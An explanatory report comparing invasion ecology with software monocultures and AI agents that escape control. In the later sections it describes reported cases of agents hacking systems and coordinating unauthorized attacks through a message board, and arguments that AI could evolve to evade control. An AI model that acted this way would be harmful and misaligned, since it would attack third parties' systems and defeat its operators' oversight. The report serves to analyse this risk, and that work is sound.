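# Why islands, disturbed land and monocultures are invaded, and whether uniform software is as vulnerable to AI agents

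## What it means for a place to be easy to invade

A biological invasion starts when people carry a species, on purpose or by accident, to a region outside its native range, where ecologists call it alien or exotic. Human migration, transport and trade have taken plants and animals across oceans, mountain ranges and climate zones that used to stop them. *Biotic Invasions* (Mack, Simberloff and colleagues, 2000) uses the word "invader" only for those that establish a new range, multiply in it and persist.

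Most alien species never get that far, but some places still have many of them. Ecologists have argued since Charles Elton took up the subject in 1958 about whether those places are more vulnerable or have simply received more newcomers. The same question applies to a network of thousands of computers running identical software, where the newcomer would be an AI agent that has escaped its operator's control.

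People call a place "easy to invade" when it already has many alien species, when the next newcomer is likely to establish itself, or when a newcomer would badly damage it. Any one of these can be true without the others.

### From the ship to the damage

*Global Patterns of Plant Invasions and the Concept of Invasibility* (Lonsdale, 1999) recounts an example from Alfred Crosby's history of European expansion. Explorers, pirates and whalers left pigs on islands as a supply of meat, and the pigs soon became abundant and did enormous damage to the native vegetation.

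The *invasion stages* entry in the glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, divides an invasion into transport, introduction, establishment and spread, with barriers that a species must overcome along the way. The stages matter because a species can stop at any of them. In *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions*, Blackburn, Pysek and colleagues (2011) wanted a single scheme for all biologists, because those studying different organisms and habitats had mostly adopted different ones.

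The pig's first barrier was the sea, and crossing it by ship was the transport stage. A pig penned on deck has only been transported, and it is introduced when a sailor lands it and lets it go. The species is established once the pigs survive and breed well enough to sustain a population without further introductions. A lone boar that lives for years on an island doesn't meet that definition, and neither does a herd that would die out without new pigs from passing ships. If a herd does become established, its descendants can spread inland from the landing beach until they reach the sea again and need another ship.

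Ecologists often add impact, meaning the harm the species does, to the end of the list. It fits awkwardly there because harm doesn't always follow spread. A few pigs can root up the last stand of a rare plant before they have spread anywhere, and a weed can cover half a country without doing noticeable damage.

### Arrivals multiplied by survival

Lonsdale's paper is mostly a survey of alien plants at 184 sites around the world, but the part that everything else here leans on is a line of arithmetic near its beginning:

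E = I × S

In the equation E = I × S, E is the number of alien species now living in a region, I is the number that people or nature have introduced there, and S is the share of those that survive. The equation is true by definition, since S is E divided by I, but it usefully separates the level of invasion (E), which botanists can count, from the survival rate (S). Lonsdale argues that when ecologists call one region more invasible than another, they must be talking about S, the likelihood that a species which arrives there will last.

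Suppose that 1,000 alien species reach region A and 10% establish, while 200 reach region B and 30% establish. A then holds 100 alien species and B holds 60, so A has the higher level of invasion, but B is more invasible. If the numbers of arrivals were swapped, B would hold 300 alien species and A would hold 20. Someone who had only the original counts of 100 and 60 would wrongly conclude that A's plant life was weaker, though A might well be the right place for quarantine officers because more species arrive there.

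Many studies report the level of invasion as a percentage of all the species present, but this doesn't solve the problem. If A has 100 alien species and 1,900 natives, while B has 60 aliens and 240 natives, aliens make up 5% of the species in A and 20% in B. B correctly ranks as more invasible, but because it has fewer natives, not because of differences in survival. Lonsdale also found that the alien share falls as sites get larger, so a percentage doesn't remove the effect of size, which is the usual reason for preferring it.

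Lonsdale writes survival, S, as the product of four rates: survival after competition with native plants, after grazing and disease, after chance events such as a drought in the first year, and after any mismatch between the species and its new climate. Because the rates multiply, a species with a 50% chance at each has about a 6% chance of surviving all four. Resident species can lower a newcomer's survival through competition, grazing and disease, which ecologists call biotic resistance. Disturbance (fire, ploughing, clearing, or anything else that removes residents and frees resources) weakens this resistance by removing competitors. Lonsdale attributes chance and climate mismatch to the newcomer alone, which is a little odd, since a mismatch depends on both the species and the climate, and he elsewhere lists climate among the things that make a region invasible.

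He is surely right that S depends on which species arrive as well as on where they arrive. His best example is the deliberate release of 466 pasture species into the savannas of northern Australia. About 60 of them, or 13%, survived in the wild and became weeds. The expected rate for a random set of introduced species was on the order of 0.1%, which would have been less than one species. But people had chosen these plants for being hardy, vigorous competitors and, in nearly every case, native to savannas elsewhere. The 13% rate is therefore poor evidence that Australian savanna is unusually easy to invade. For the same reason, the 10% and 30% rates in the two imaginary regions measure invasibility only if similar species went to both.

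The number of individuals arriving also matters, but Lonsdale's I is only the number of species. Propagule pressure is how many individuals arrive and how often, where a propagule is anything that can start a new population, such as a seed or a pregnant rat. The number of species arriving is called colonization pressure, which is strictly what I measures, though Lonsdale calls it propagule pressure. Suppose that each seed of some plant has a 1% chance of founding a population, independently of the others. Ten seeds give the species just under a 10% chance of establishing, and a hundred give it 63%, so survival rises more than sixfold with the same plant and the same soil. Invasibility therefore has to mean how easily newcomers establish after allowing for the number of arrivals, including the number of individuals.

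### The missing failures

This would be simple to calculate with complete records, but as Lonsdale points out, we rarely know how many introduced species failed. A botanist surveying a nature reserve records the plants growing there, not the seeds that arrived in a sack of grain and died in their first dry season. A whaler who landed pigs and sailed on may never have learned whether they survived, and historians had less reason to write about the islands where the pigs starved. Deliberate releases are the exception, at least when an agency ran them and kept its files, which is why Lonsdale could give a denominator of 466 for his 13%.

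S can't be calculated from E without I. A region with 100 alien species could have kept 10% of 1,000 arrivals or half of 200. Trusting incomplete records is worse than having none, because missing failures inflate the survival rate. If Region A's records included only 150 of its 900 failures, its survival rate would appear to be 100 in 250, or 40%, and A would look easier to invade than B.

Lonsdale reanalysed figures for 52 national parks in the United States and South Africa and confirmed that parks with more visitors have more alien plants, even after he allowed for the number of native species, which stands in for the size and variety of the park. Tourists may bring in seeds on their cars, which would raise I, or disturb the ground, which would raise S, and the figures fit both explanations. Most studies that try to explain differences in the number of alien species between places have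 the same problem, because several histories of species arriving and disappearing could have produced each count. Lonsdale thought that experiments on whether diverse communities resist invaders could avoid this problem by introducing the same set of species into each community.

### Harm is a separate matter

E = I × S does not measure the damage alien species cause. Lonsdale says he could not tell from his data which species caused pest problems and which had settled in harmlessly.

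In a third region, C, five alien species have arrived and one has established, a rat that eats the eggs of ground-nesting birds. C has by far the lowest level of invasion of the three regions, and its survival rate, 20%, is between A's and B's. But if the 160 aliens in A and B are mostly roadside weeds, C may have lost more than A and B combined. The damage depends on what the newcomer does and whether the resident species have any defence against it, so a place can be hard to enter but easily damaged by a species that gets in.

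The answer also depends on what one counts. Someone who counted only lost bird species might rate an island full of pigs as unharmed, even if the pigs had ruined its vegetation.

### AI agents and the systems they enter

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. It might search the web, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. No sharp line separates an agent from an ordinary chatbot. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) treats autonomy as a scale and argues that the risks outweigh the benefits at the top of it.

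A released agent acts on outside systems without its operator's authorization or control. As with alien species, the release can be accidental. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class, which led to what Axios called the country's first known autonomous AI hack. A far larger case involved OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other people to use. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) describes how agents set up a message board inside OpenAI's infrastructure, shared the vulnerabilities they had found there, and coordinated unauthorized attacks on other organisations' systems.

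Both of these were introductions, which don't show that an agent could establish itself. Crawley and Tanaka treat that question much as an ecologist would. Agents run out of computing budget, lose access to the machines they run on, or get caught and shut down, so adding one agent proves little. A population grows only if additions outpace losses. They count copying a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that define the model) onto somebody else's server as an addition only if the result is a running system that can help to add more. Weights stored on a disk are no closer to establishing a population than the lone boar was, and may be further from it.

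For an AI agent, the recipient system is the computers and networks it gets into, just as the island was for the pig. Two properties of such systems come up repeatedly in comparisons with ecology.

In farming, a monoculture is a field of one crop, often of one variety. A software monoculture is a large number of machines that run the same software and so share its flaws. If a bug lets an outsider take control of one machine, the same method will tend to work on every other machine where the bug hasn't been fixed.

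Tight coupling means that the parts of a system depend on each other so closely that a failure in one reaches the others before anyone can step in. Large modern systems are often both tightly coupled and uniform, but a system can have either property without the other. Uniformity affects how many machines a single method of attack can break into, while coupling affects how far a failure spreads from the first machine. Ten thousand identical laptops in ten thousand separate homes are a monoculture with hardly any coupling, because one can fail and the others carry on. A hospital whose records, pharmacy and laboratory programs come from different makers is not a monoculture, but it is tightly coupled if each program stops as soon as another stops responding.

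This report draws on invasion ecology partly because people who write about AI risk already do. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three risk indicators from ecological models. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a forum post, uses invasive species on islands to argue about superintelligence and gives rabbits in Australia as an example, although Lonsdale's tables class Australia with the continents. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects past frequencies of disaster as starting points for estimating the chance that AI more capable than people would wipe out humanity. One of its dozens of entries is a rough rate for introduced mammals, in which each predator added about 0.6 percentage points to the chance that a given bird species went extinct and each plant-eater added nothing. Freitas-Groff calls the whole exercise rough, and his range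 for human extinction by 2070 runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The birds lived on islands, and the same predators might have produced a different rate on a continent. Anyone who applies the island figure to AI therefore assumes that the systems an AI would enter are about as defenceless as those islands were.

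## Two explanations of why some places hold more invaders

Some ecologists attribute the difference between heavily and lightly invaded places to Lonsdale's S, the survival rate, because resident species in some places leave newcomers food and room or do little to stop them. Others attribute it to I, the number of species introduced. Almost all agree that both have some effect, but they disagree about which to assume when they have only a list of the alien species already there.

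### Elton's case against simple communities

Charles Elton was an Oxford zoologist who had spent most of his career studying the rise and fall of animal populations. In *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants* (1958), he claimed that simple communities are more easily upset than rich ones, meaning that their populations swing more violently and that newcomers invade them more easily. He gave six lines of evidence in a few pages of a chapter on conservation, and warned that so short a summary "can really only introduce a point of view, not prove it".

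Elton started with the simplest mathematical models of one predator and one prey. In these models, plentiful prey feed a growing number of predators, which eat the prey down and then starve, after which the prey recover. Both populations keep rising and falling even if the weather never changes. In the 1930s the Russian ecologist Georgy Gause kept one prey species with one predator in controlled laboratory conditions, and one or both tended to die out. When he gave the prey somewhere to hide, this either happened later or the predator starved. He could keep both species going by adding a few animals from outside, though their numbers still swung widely. Elton saw the same thing in an orchard that a farmer sprays in spring and that insects recolonize from the hedges in summer.

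Elton's third line of evidence was that natural habitats seemed much more vulnerable on islands than on continents, especially on oceanic islands with few native species. Even Britain, which the sea cut off before all its species had returned after the last Ice Age, had about twice as many wild deer and rodent species when he wrote as it had at the Norman Conquest. This example could equally support the other explanation, since Elton says people brought in the extra species.

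Farmland came fourth. Farmers grow foreign crops without most of their usual insects, plant them in monocultures, and kill other species there. Elton thought that invasions and outbreaks happened most often on such land. By contrast, Wytham Woods, the rich woodland near Oxford where his group worked, had only three or four prominent invaders. He admitted exceptions, including the grey squirrel in English woods and the prickly pear in Australia.

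The fifth came from a conversation with three foresters who worked in British Guiana, British Honduras and tropical India. After Elton had spent an hour explaining insect outbreaks to them, one said that they didn't have any. A Dutch forest ecologist, Voute, had suggested that a rainforest holds so many predators and parasites that some will always attack a species that becomes unusually common. Elton accepted this as part of the explanation. He added the example of scrub typhus in Malaya, an infection that had been very rare in the forest but became dangerous after people cleared the trees and a foreign grass, rat and mite took over the open ground.

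Orchards were his last and best example. In Nova Scotia, growers switched sprays against a fungus on apple trees. The old spray had killed scale insects (small sap-suckers) along with one of their predators and one of their parasites. The new one still killed the predator and the parasite but spared the scale insects, which multiplied enormously. DDT had much the same effect on the European red mite, which has at least 45 predators in the orchards of Essex. Neglected orchards had few red mites.

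The orchards come close to an experiment, because the growers changed the spray and an outbreak followed. But the scale insects and mites were already established, so the outbreaks are evidence about how abundant a pest becomes, not how easily it gets in. Most of the list has the same limitation. Simberloff and Ricciardi (2020), in *Foreword to Chapter Eight*, written for the book's second edition, count only one of the six as directly about invasions and one more as indirectly about them. They also report that Elton later took back his claim about the rainforests. With more data, he decided that outbreaks had been scarce because so much of the forest was still undisturbed.

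### What residents do to a newcomer

Elton's followers have better arguments than his list, because they explain how a community might keep a species out. The most familiar mechanism is the "vacant niche". A species' niche is roughly the range of conditions it can live in and the resources it lives on. If an island has one finch that eats small seeds and another that eats large ones, nothing eats the medium-sized seeds, and a finch with a medium-sized beak will find enough food there, though it probably wouldn't on a mainland with ten kinds of finch.

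*Elton Revisited* (Levine and D'Antonio, 1999), a review of the evidence on diversity and invasion, traces this idea to Robert MacArthur's models of species arranged along a scale of resources such as seed size. The more species share the scale, the more completely they use the resources. *Niche tradeoffs, neutrality, and community structure* (Tilman, 2004) added chance to the theory. A seedling has to survive random accidents while it grows to maturity on the light, water and nutrients the resident species have left. If they have left little, it grows slowly and is exposed to accidents for longer, so it is more likely to die before it matures.

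Case (1990), in *Invasion resistance arises in strongly interacting species-rich model competition communities*, modeled this with equations for competing species. He assembled stable communities of different sizes, then added invaders with competitive strengths drawn at random from the same distribution as the residents'. According to Levine and D'Antonio, invaders failed more often in communities with more species, and many failed even when they competed as well as the residents. A species-rich community could settle into several different states, depending on which species were already common. Under those conditions, a newcomer that arrives in small numbers loses, though it might have won in large numbers. The number of arrivals therefore matters a great deal even in a model built on Elton's side of the argument.

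Levine and D'Antonio found that all the mathematical models they reviewed agreed with Case, but they thought the models settled little. In the models, every species interacts with every other, which is realistic only for close neighbours, and the invaders resemble the residents. They suspected that diversity would do little against an invader that is a much stronger competitor or lives on something no resident uses. A pig arriving on an island without large mammals fits that description fairly well. Residents can also help a newcomer by suppressing its competitors, and in some models that include these indirect effects, certain diverse communities are easier to invade.

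Competition is only part of biotic resistance. Elton's favourite puzzle was the white dead-nettle, which has grown on British roadsides and waste ground for hundreds of years without spreading into the natural vegetation. He couldn't explain why, but the example still supports his view, because the roadside plants have presumably scattered plenty of seed into nearby fields and woods in that time.

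A newcomer may also have left its enemies at home. *Foreword to Chapter Six* (Simberloff and Ricciardi, 2020) retells Elton's comparison of eucalyptus trees in three places. Growers brought eucalyptus to California as seed, and when Elton wrote, no insects, native or introduced, were eating the trees there. New Zealand and South Africa had imported young trees with Australian insects on them, and those insects plagued the plantations. Since 1983, many of the same pests have reached California. The difference came from how people shipped the trees, so it doesn't show that California had weaker defences than New Zealand. Missing enemies make one place easier to invade than another only if it has fewer resident predators and diseases that can attack an unfamiliar species, which is plausible for a remote island but less so for California.

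The last mechanism is that residents may never have evolved a defence against a particular kind of enemy. A bird whose ancestors nested safely on the ground for a million years has no instinct to avoid a rat. Disease can work the same way. Elton knew that grey squirrels from North America were replacing Britain's red squirrels, but he didn't know that the greys carry a pox virus that kills the reds. Defenceless prey can help a predator establish by feeding it well, but mostly they increase the damage it does once established. Levine and D'Antonio complain that Elton never properly separated establishment from damage, and that much of the later literature copied him.

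Another version of this argument is based on how many species have ever reached a place, rather than how many live there now. Levine and D'Antonio describe a model by Law and Morton in which communities drew their members from a small or a large pool of species. All of them ended up with about five species, but those drawn from the larger pool were harder to invade because more kinds of species had already had a chance to settle there. An island might then be easier to invade than a mainland wood with the same number of species, because so few species had ever reached the island.

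### May's challenge, and what it leaves standing

Ecologists before the 1970s mostly agreed with Elton that diversity made communities stable. In 1972 Robert May, a physicist by training, asked what happens in a large community whose species affect each other at random, and got the opposite answer. Such a community is almost certain to be stable only if

s√(SC) < 1

Here S is the number of species (not Lonsdale's survival rate), and C is the connectance, the chance that any two species affect each other. The interaction strength, s, is the standard deviation of those effects, which are as likely to help as to harm. The 1 on the right is how strongly each species limits its own numbers, for instance by crowding. Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, and Jacquet (2016) write it as d because its value can differ from 1.

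Suppose C is 0.1 and s is 0.3. With 100 species, the left side is 0.3 × √10, or 0.95, so the community is stable. With 200 species, it is 0.3 × √20, or 1.34, so the community is unstable. The threshold is about 111 species. The square root appears because each species is affected by about S × C others. Some raise its numbers and others lower them, so their effects partly cancel, and the combined effect grows only with the square root of how many there are. Each species' own tendency to return to its normal numbers doesn't grow as species are added. Once the combined effect of the others outweighs that tendency, a small disturbance grows instead of dying away.

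This was a serious problem for anyone who thought that complexity mathematically brings stability. The usual reply is that real communities aren't random. May noted that in earlier simulations, communities of twelve species with 15% connectance were essentially never stable, while those with the same number of species in three separate blocks of four were stable about 35% of the time. In a 2000 review, McCann argued that losing species leaves stronger interactions on average, and so a less stable ecosystem. Allesina and Tang compared different kinds of relationship. With C at 0.1 and s at 0.5, a random community exceeds May's limit at 41 species, while a predator-prey community stays stable until 303 and a mixture of competitors and mutual helpers becomes unstable at 15. They also found that weak interactions make predator-prey communities less stable, which is in tension with McCann's argument.

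But none of this bears directly on invasions, because May's condition concerns what happens after a small change in the numbers of the species already present, and the newcomer isn't one of them. A newcomer can invade if a few individuals would increase while the residents are at their usual numbers. Two finch species, one eating small seeds and the other large, can coexist stably and still leave all the medium-sized seeds to a third. A newcomer can also fail to invade an unstable community because it finds nothing to eat there.

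Case's model separates stability from resistance to invasion. He introduced invaders only into stable communities, so his result shows how adding species affects a newcomer's chances when the community is already stable. In theory, then, adding species can make a community less likely to be stable but, if it is stable, harder to invade. May's result weakens Elton's claim about population swings but not his claim about invasions. Part of the confusion arises because ecologists often count resistance to invasion as one kind of stability, and Levine and D'Antonio think that arguments about the other kinds influenced how ecologists thought about invasion.

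The two may still be related in practice. In *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities* (2025), Hu, Barbier and colleagues found that microbial communities with fluctuating populations were easier to invade than stable ones, and also more diverse. Only the first finding fits Elton's view. Jonathan Levine, who was not involved in the study, told Quanta Magazine that nobody had fully explored the question before (*The Ecosystem Dynamics That Can Make or Break an Invasion*, 2025).

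### Arrivals as the explanation to beat

People who credit the number of arrivals think the other explanation starts too late, after a species has already arrived. A species that never reaches a place can't invade it, and one that arrives often and in large numbers will eventually succeed by chance. Members of a large release can find mates, and repeated releases give a species another chance after a bad winter. The National Academies, which advise the United States government on science, say that salmon and trout are far more likely to colonize a lake if people stock it heavily or often. They also mention that invasions increased during the Second World War and the wars in Korea and Vietnam.

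In *Propagule pressure*, Colautti, Grigorovich and MacIsaac (2006) propose that propagule pressure should serve as the null model for invasions. A null model describes what a researcher should expect to see if the process of interest has no effect. Anyone who claims that a habitat is vulnerable, or that a species is a good invader, would first have to show that differences in arrivals can't explain the pattern.

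If every introduced species had the same 15% chance of establishing, whatever its traits, the established species still wouldn't look like a random sample of the world's species, because the introduced ones weren't a random sample either. People choose which species to carry, and only those that survive the voyage arrive. Places can also differ in how many alien species they hold simply because more species are introduced to some than to others. If 200 species reach a port and 20 reach a remote valley, a 15% chance gives the port 30 established aliens and the valley 3, even though both are equally easy to invade.

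Colautti and colleagues call these distortions "propagule biases" and give several examples. The world's invasive birds tend to come from seven of about 204 families, among them ducks and pheasants, which people like to have around. In the Great Lakes region, the more widespread form of a water plant called flowering rush has larger flowers than the other form but produces far fewer viable seeds. People had probably planted it more, which could explain its wider spread. A series of species from one part of the world has also invaded the lakes. Ecologists have suggested that early invaders made things easier for later ones, a process known as invasional meltdown, but ships that keep sailing the same route could produce the same series.

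They then went through about 1,000 abstracts and counted results. Only 70 of the 242 studies they used had considered propagule pressure. More arrivals went with more invasion in 55 of the 64 comparisons that examined it, and with less invasion in none. For comparisons between habitats, the figure was 42 out of 49. The results for the number of resident species were not as consistent. Habitats with more species were more invaded in 27 comparisons, less invaded in 39, and no different in 16.

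This count is crude. It gives small and large effects the same weight, some of the studies cover the same introductions, and abstracts tend to leave out null results. Colautti and colleagues acknowledge the last two problems, and also that cause could run the other way if people keep introducing species that do well. They reply that arrivals also predict accidental invasions, in which nobody chose the species, and that experiments with deliberate releases of insects for pest control find the same effect. The experiments are convincing, but the accidental cases are less so because one of them, Lonsdale's result on park visitors, fits either explanation.

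A related proposal, *Colonization pressure*, uses the number of species arriving as a second null model, which matters more for counting the alien species in a place. A place that receives a million seeds of one grass could end up with one alien species, while a botanical garden with a few seeds of each of a thousand plants might end up with dozens.

The null model is not a complete theory of invasions, and Colautti and colleagues do not claim that it is. In their count, disturbed habitats and those with more available resources were more invaded, and they cite experiments in which this remained true after every plot had received the same number of seeds. Arrivals also can't explain why so many species fail, which must be due to the species, the place or bad luck. Without records of arrivals, nobody can rule out the null model, but the cause should then be reported as unknown rather than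 attributed to arrivals.

### Where the predictions part

If Elton's explanation is right, the same species, released in the same numbers, should establish more often on islands than on a mainland with a similar climate. The gap should be widest on remote islands that few species had reached before people came. If the number of arrivals explains the difference, the gap should disappear once researchers account for how many releases were made, including those that failed. Islands would then have many alien species because ships stopped there and settlers brought familiar plants and animals, and an island that nobody visited would have few. Heavy damage on islands is consistent with both explanations, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

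Both explanations also predict more aliens on disturbed land, since people spill seeds around roads, farms and building sites. They predict different results when an experimenter sows the same number of seeds on dug and undug ground. If disturbance makes land easier to invade, more plants should establish on the dug plots. The fluctuating-resources theory adds that this will happen when digging frees light or nutrients faster than the resident plants can use them. If the number of arriving seeds matters instead, about as many plants should establish on dug plots as on undug ones, and a landslide far from any road should stay almost free of aliens despite its bare soil.

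The two explanations differ most clearly about species-poor communities. Elton's predicts that removing resident species from a plot will let in more newcomers, as long as the supply of newcomers stays the same. The other predicts that the number of resident species shouldn't matter much, and that richer places may well hold more aliens if whatever brings in native species brings in aliens too. Levine and D'Antonio give the example of rivers, where the supply of seeds and the number of resident species rise together. A survey of a river bank could therefore find the most alien species where there are the most native ones, even if each native species makes it slightly harder for an alien to get in. This is one way to explain what ecologists call the invasion paradox.

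## The case for and against comparing uniform software with a vulnerable habitat

In September 2003, seven computer security experts warned in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) that almost everyone's computer had the same flaws because almost everyone used Microsoft Windows, so a single attack could reach them all. Their argument was much like Elton's about farmland, and they recommended using a mix of operating systems, as a careful farmer grows more than one crop.

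### The same flaw in every machine

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The worms of that period were fixed-exploit worms, each with a set list of software flaws it could use to get in; Nimda had five. Such a worm cannot infect a computer that has none of the flaws on its list, so its author would normally have to guess what software the victims run. But by one market estimate Windows had 94% of American consumer sales in 2002, so an author who guessed Windows would usually be right.

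Dan Geer, the report's lead author, has a doctorate in biostatistics and described the spread of a worm as an epidemic. In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), a pair of short columns for and against the idea, he wrote that an attack turns each victim into an attacker, just as an infected person becomes infectious. He thought worms spread most easily when all the machines are identical, because then there are no decisions to make and the worm only has to find computers it hasn't reached.

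Spare equipment is the usual protection against failure, but according to Geer and colleagues it protects only against random faults, and failures that spread require diversity. A hospital with two generators is fairly safe from a random breakdown, because both will rarely break on the same night. A second server with the same software doesn't protect against a worm, because whatever got into the first will get into the second.

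Suppose a company has 1,000 computers, and any given operating system has a 10% chance this year of containing a flaw that attackers exploit before its maker fixes it. If all the computers run one system, the company has a 10% chance of losing all of them. If it divides them equally among ten systems with unrelated flaws, it still loses 100 computers on average, but the chance of losing all 1,000 falls to one in ten billion. However, the chance that attackers get in somewhere rises from 10% to 65%.

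The alternative is to patch flaws as they turn up. Geer and colleagues expected that ordinary users, who neither understand their computers nor want to, would not install the patches, and neither would the operators of critical infrastructure, who can't risk an update that breaks something. Microsoft issued 39 mandatory patches from January to mid-September 2003, or about one every six days. When the Slammer worm struck, the patch for the flaw it used was already six months old.

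They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry, and thought this would make the problem moot. Geer's later evidence suggests that this limit was too high. In ACM Queue's *The Evolution of Security*, he cited simulations from George Mason University in which the risk of general collapse jumped when about 40% of computers were alike. If two systems each ran on half the computers, both would exceed that level.

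The same essay has a better biological example than the farmer's crops. A honeybee queen mates with about 12 males, at some risk to the hive, since she may not find her way back. Researchers compared colonies whose workers all had one father with colonies whose workers had several. Both kinds were equally likely to become infected, but more workers survived in the more diverse colonies.

### AI that evolves

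The worms of 2003 did only what their programmers had written. In their paper *Evolvable AI*, published in the journal PNAS in April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels consider what would happen if AI systems began to change as they spread. They argue that AI may soon meet the conditions for Darwinian evolution, which are that systems get copied with variations, pass those variations on, and leave more or fewer copies because of them.

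They distinguish two scenarios. In the "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce, as a farmer does with cattle. In the "ecosystem" scenario, AI systems reproduce in an open environment, and the variants that spread best become common, whether or not anyone wants them. Tierra, a program from more than 30 years ago, is a small-scale example. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes how its self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time. Some evolved into parasites that skipped the resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. Those neighbours evolved resistance, and later parasites of the parasites appeared.

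Müller and colleagues think that AI development could slide from the first scenario into the second. Breeding cows for milk doesn't make them better at escaping, but developers breed AI for intelligence, which could help it escape control. Partial control could make things worse, because an imperfect attempt to stop AI from copying itself would leave behind the systems best at evading it, much as antibiotics leave behind resistant bacteria. The researchers acknowledge, however, that known agents can't fully replicate themselves and that the open-ended experiments remain in sandboxes (isolated test environments).

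The press soon turned this into a story about invasive species. TechRadar's headline, *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, puts the comparison in quotation marks, but the article doesn't attribute the words to anyone. The paper's abstract doesn't mention invasive species, and neither does *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The release uses antibiotics, pesticides and the rabies virus as its examples, so the phrase is probably the headline writer's. Perrigo (2026) made the comparison himself in TIME, in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

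### Matching the habitats to the computers

*Evolvable AI* is mostly about the newcomer. A comparison with habitats must also describe the places the newcomer might enter, and some of the similarities between software and habitats are better supported than others.

The comparison between monocultures and shared software has been in print the longest. In 2002, the year before Geer's report, two biologists wrote to the journal Emerging Infectious Diseases that the "electronic monoculture" of Windows made communication easier and contagion more likely. But they and Geer were comparing computers with a crop that catches a disease, which is only part of what Elton meant by a vulnerable community. Blight spreads through a potato field because every plant is susceptible to it, whereas a weed gets into a species-poor meadow because the resident plants leave light and water unused. Nimda spread like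 blight, so experiments on whether diverse meadows keep out weeds are weak evidence about software, even if they support Elton.

The closest published match for disturbed land is the large number of unpatched home computers in *CyberInsecurity*, and it isn't very close. Ecological disturbance removes residents and frees the resources they were using. In a computer network, the residents would be the administrators, monitoring programs and legitimate users, and the resources would be processor time, storage and working passwords. An abandoned server that somebody still pays for fits well, because it has plenty of resources and nobody watching them. So does a company that is moving its records to a new provider and has switched off the old monitoring before the new monitoring works. A misconfigured server fits less well, because it may have been open since the day someone installed it, without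 any disturbance. All of this is inference, and *CyberInsecurity* doesn't argue in these terms.

Comparing an island with a system that has never met a particular kind of attacker is also an inference. Freitas-Groff didn't use his island figures to identify weak networks. Geer and colleagues came close to the idea when they noted, in a passage about Microsoft's software, that programmers pay more attention to security in components that deal with outside software than in those that "expect to speak only to friends". A component of the second kind is a little like a ground-nesting bird on an island without rats. A factory's control system might be another example, if its designers assumed that no outsider would connect to it.

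This comparison has three weaknesses. Isolation can leave a system undefended, but it also keeps most attackers away, so a system that is easy to invade might still have a low level of invasion. Birds need many generations to evolve a fear of rats, whereas an engineer can disconnect a network in a minute. Most networks have also faced human attackers for decades, so an AI agent that uses a stolen password is not a new kind of enemy in the way rats were to those birds.

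### Why computers might not be like potatoes

Critics responded to Geer's report almost at once, and some attacked its origins. RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria* (2003) pointed out that the report's publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, was a trade group close to most of Microsoft's main competitors. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of a consulting company after the report came out. The publisher's interests are a reason to check the argument, but they don't make it wrong. Geer also told a reporter that a world running only Linux, Windows' free rival, would be "just as bad".

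In a January 2004 column, ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument*, the programmer Mike Gunderloy objected that "computers are not potatoes". Apache ran more websites than Microsoft's web server, and the mail program sendmail was more widespread still, yet he said neither had suffered a worm comparable to those that hit Microsoft's software. He blamed those worms on Microsoft's shoddy programming and the number of skilled people who disliked the company. His examples are weaker than they look, because the Morris worm of 1988 spread partly through sendmail and the Slapper worm infected Linux servers running Apache in 2002. But Slapper's outbreak was far smaller than those of the worst Windows worms, so he was right that market share alone can't explain the difference.

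InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* reports industry analyst Gartenberg's view that any popular system would attract virus writers. He recalled that Macintosh users had regular trouble with viruses in the early 1990s, when Apple's market share was higher. Ecologists make the same argument about arriving species. Windows may have had more worms because more people wrote worms for it, just as a busy port may have more alien species than a remote valley because more species arrive there.

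Geer partly agreed, writing that Microsoft's near-monopoly drew a near-monopoly of the attacks. His group also estimated that Windows had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as its competitors. The estimate assumes that flaws grow with the square of the amount of code and isn't based on a count. If the estimate is right, Windows would have been easier to break into even if hardly anyone had used it. The worms of 2001 to 2003 therefore have at least three possible explanations: more attacks, more flaws per machine, and more machines with the same flaws. Nobody can separate these explanations without a record of the attacks that failed.

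Gunderloy argued more convincingly that people respond to attacks. Blight destroys a potato field once it arrives, but Microsoft's programmers began working around the clock on a fix when Slammer started to spread. He also doubted that a company could secure eight kinds of web server and five kinds of database better than one of each, since security staff are scarce. Uniformity helps here because one good patch can protect every machine, but only if people install it. Slammer spread even though a patch had been available for six months. A company can solve that problem by forcing updates onto every computer, but the same channel could then deliver a faulty or malicious update to all of them.

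### Who pays for diversity

Dave Aucsmith, who wrote the other half of *Monoculture*, thought the report had ignored the cost of diversity. Companies standardize because it makes computers cheaper to buy, run and repair, and many would have to rewrite their own programs for each new system. He compared them to airlines, which fly few types of aircraft even though a design defect could ground the whole fleet. Scott Charney, Microsoft's security strategist, argued in 2004 that putting Linux alongside Windows would only give attackers two targets. He said real diversity would take thousands of operating systems, which could hardly work together.

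Companies mostly agreed with them. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* revisited the question three years after the report. The Slammer worm had disrupted operations at Continental Airlines in 2003. The airline considered diversifying but stayed with Windows because each additional system would have needed its own specialists.

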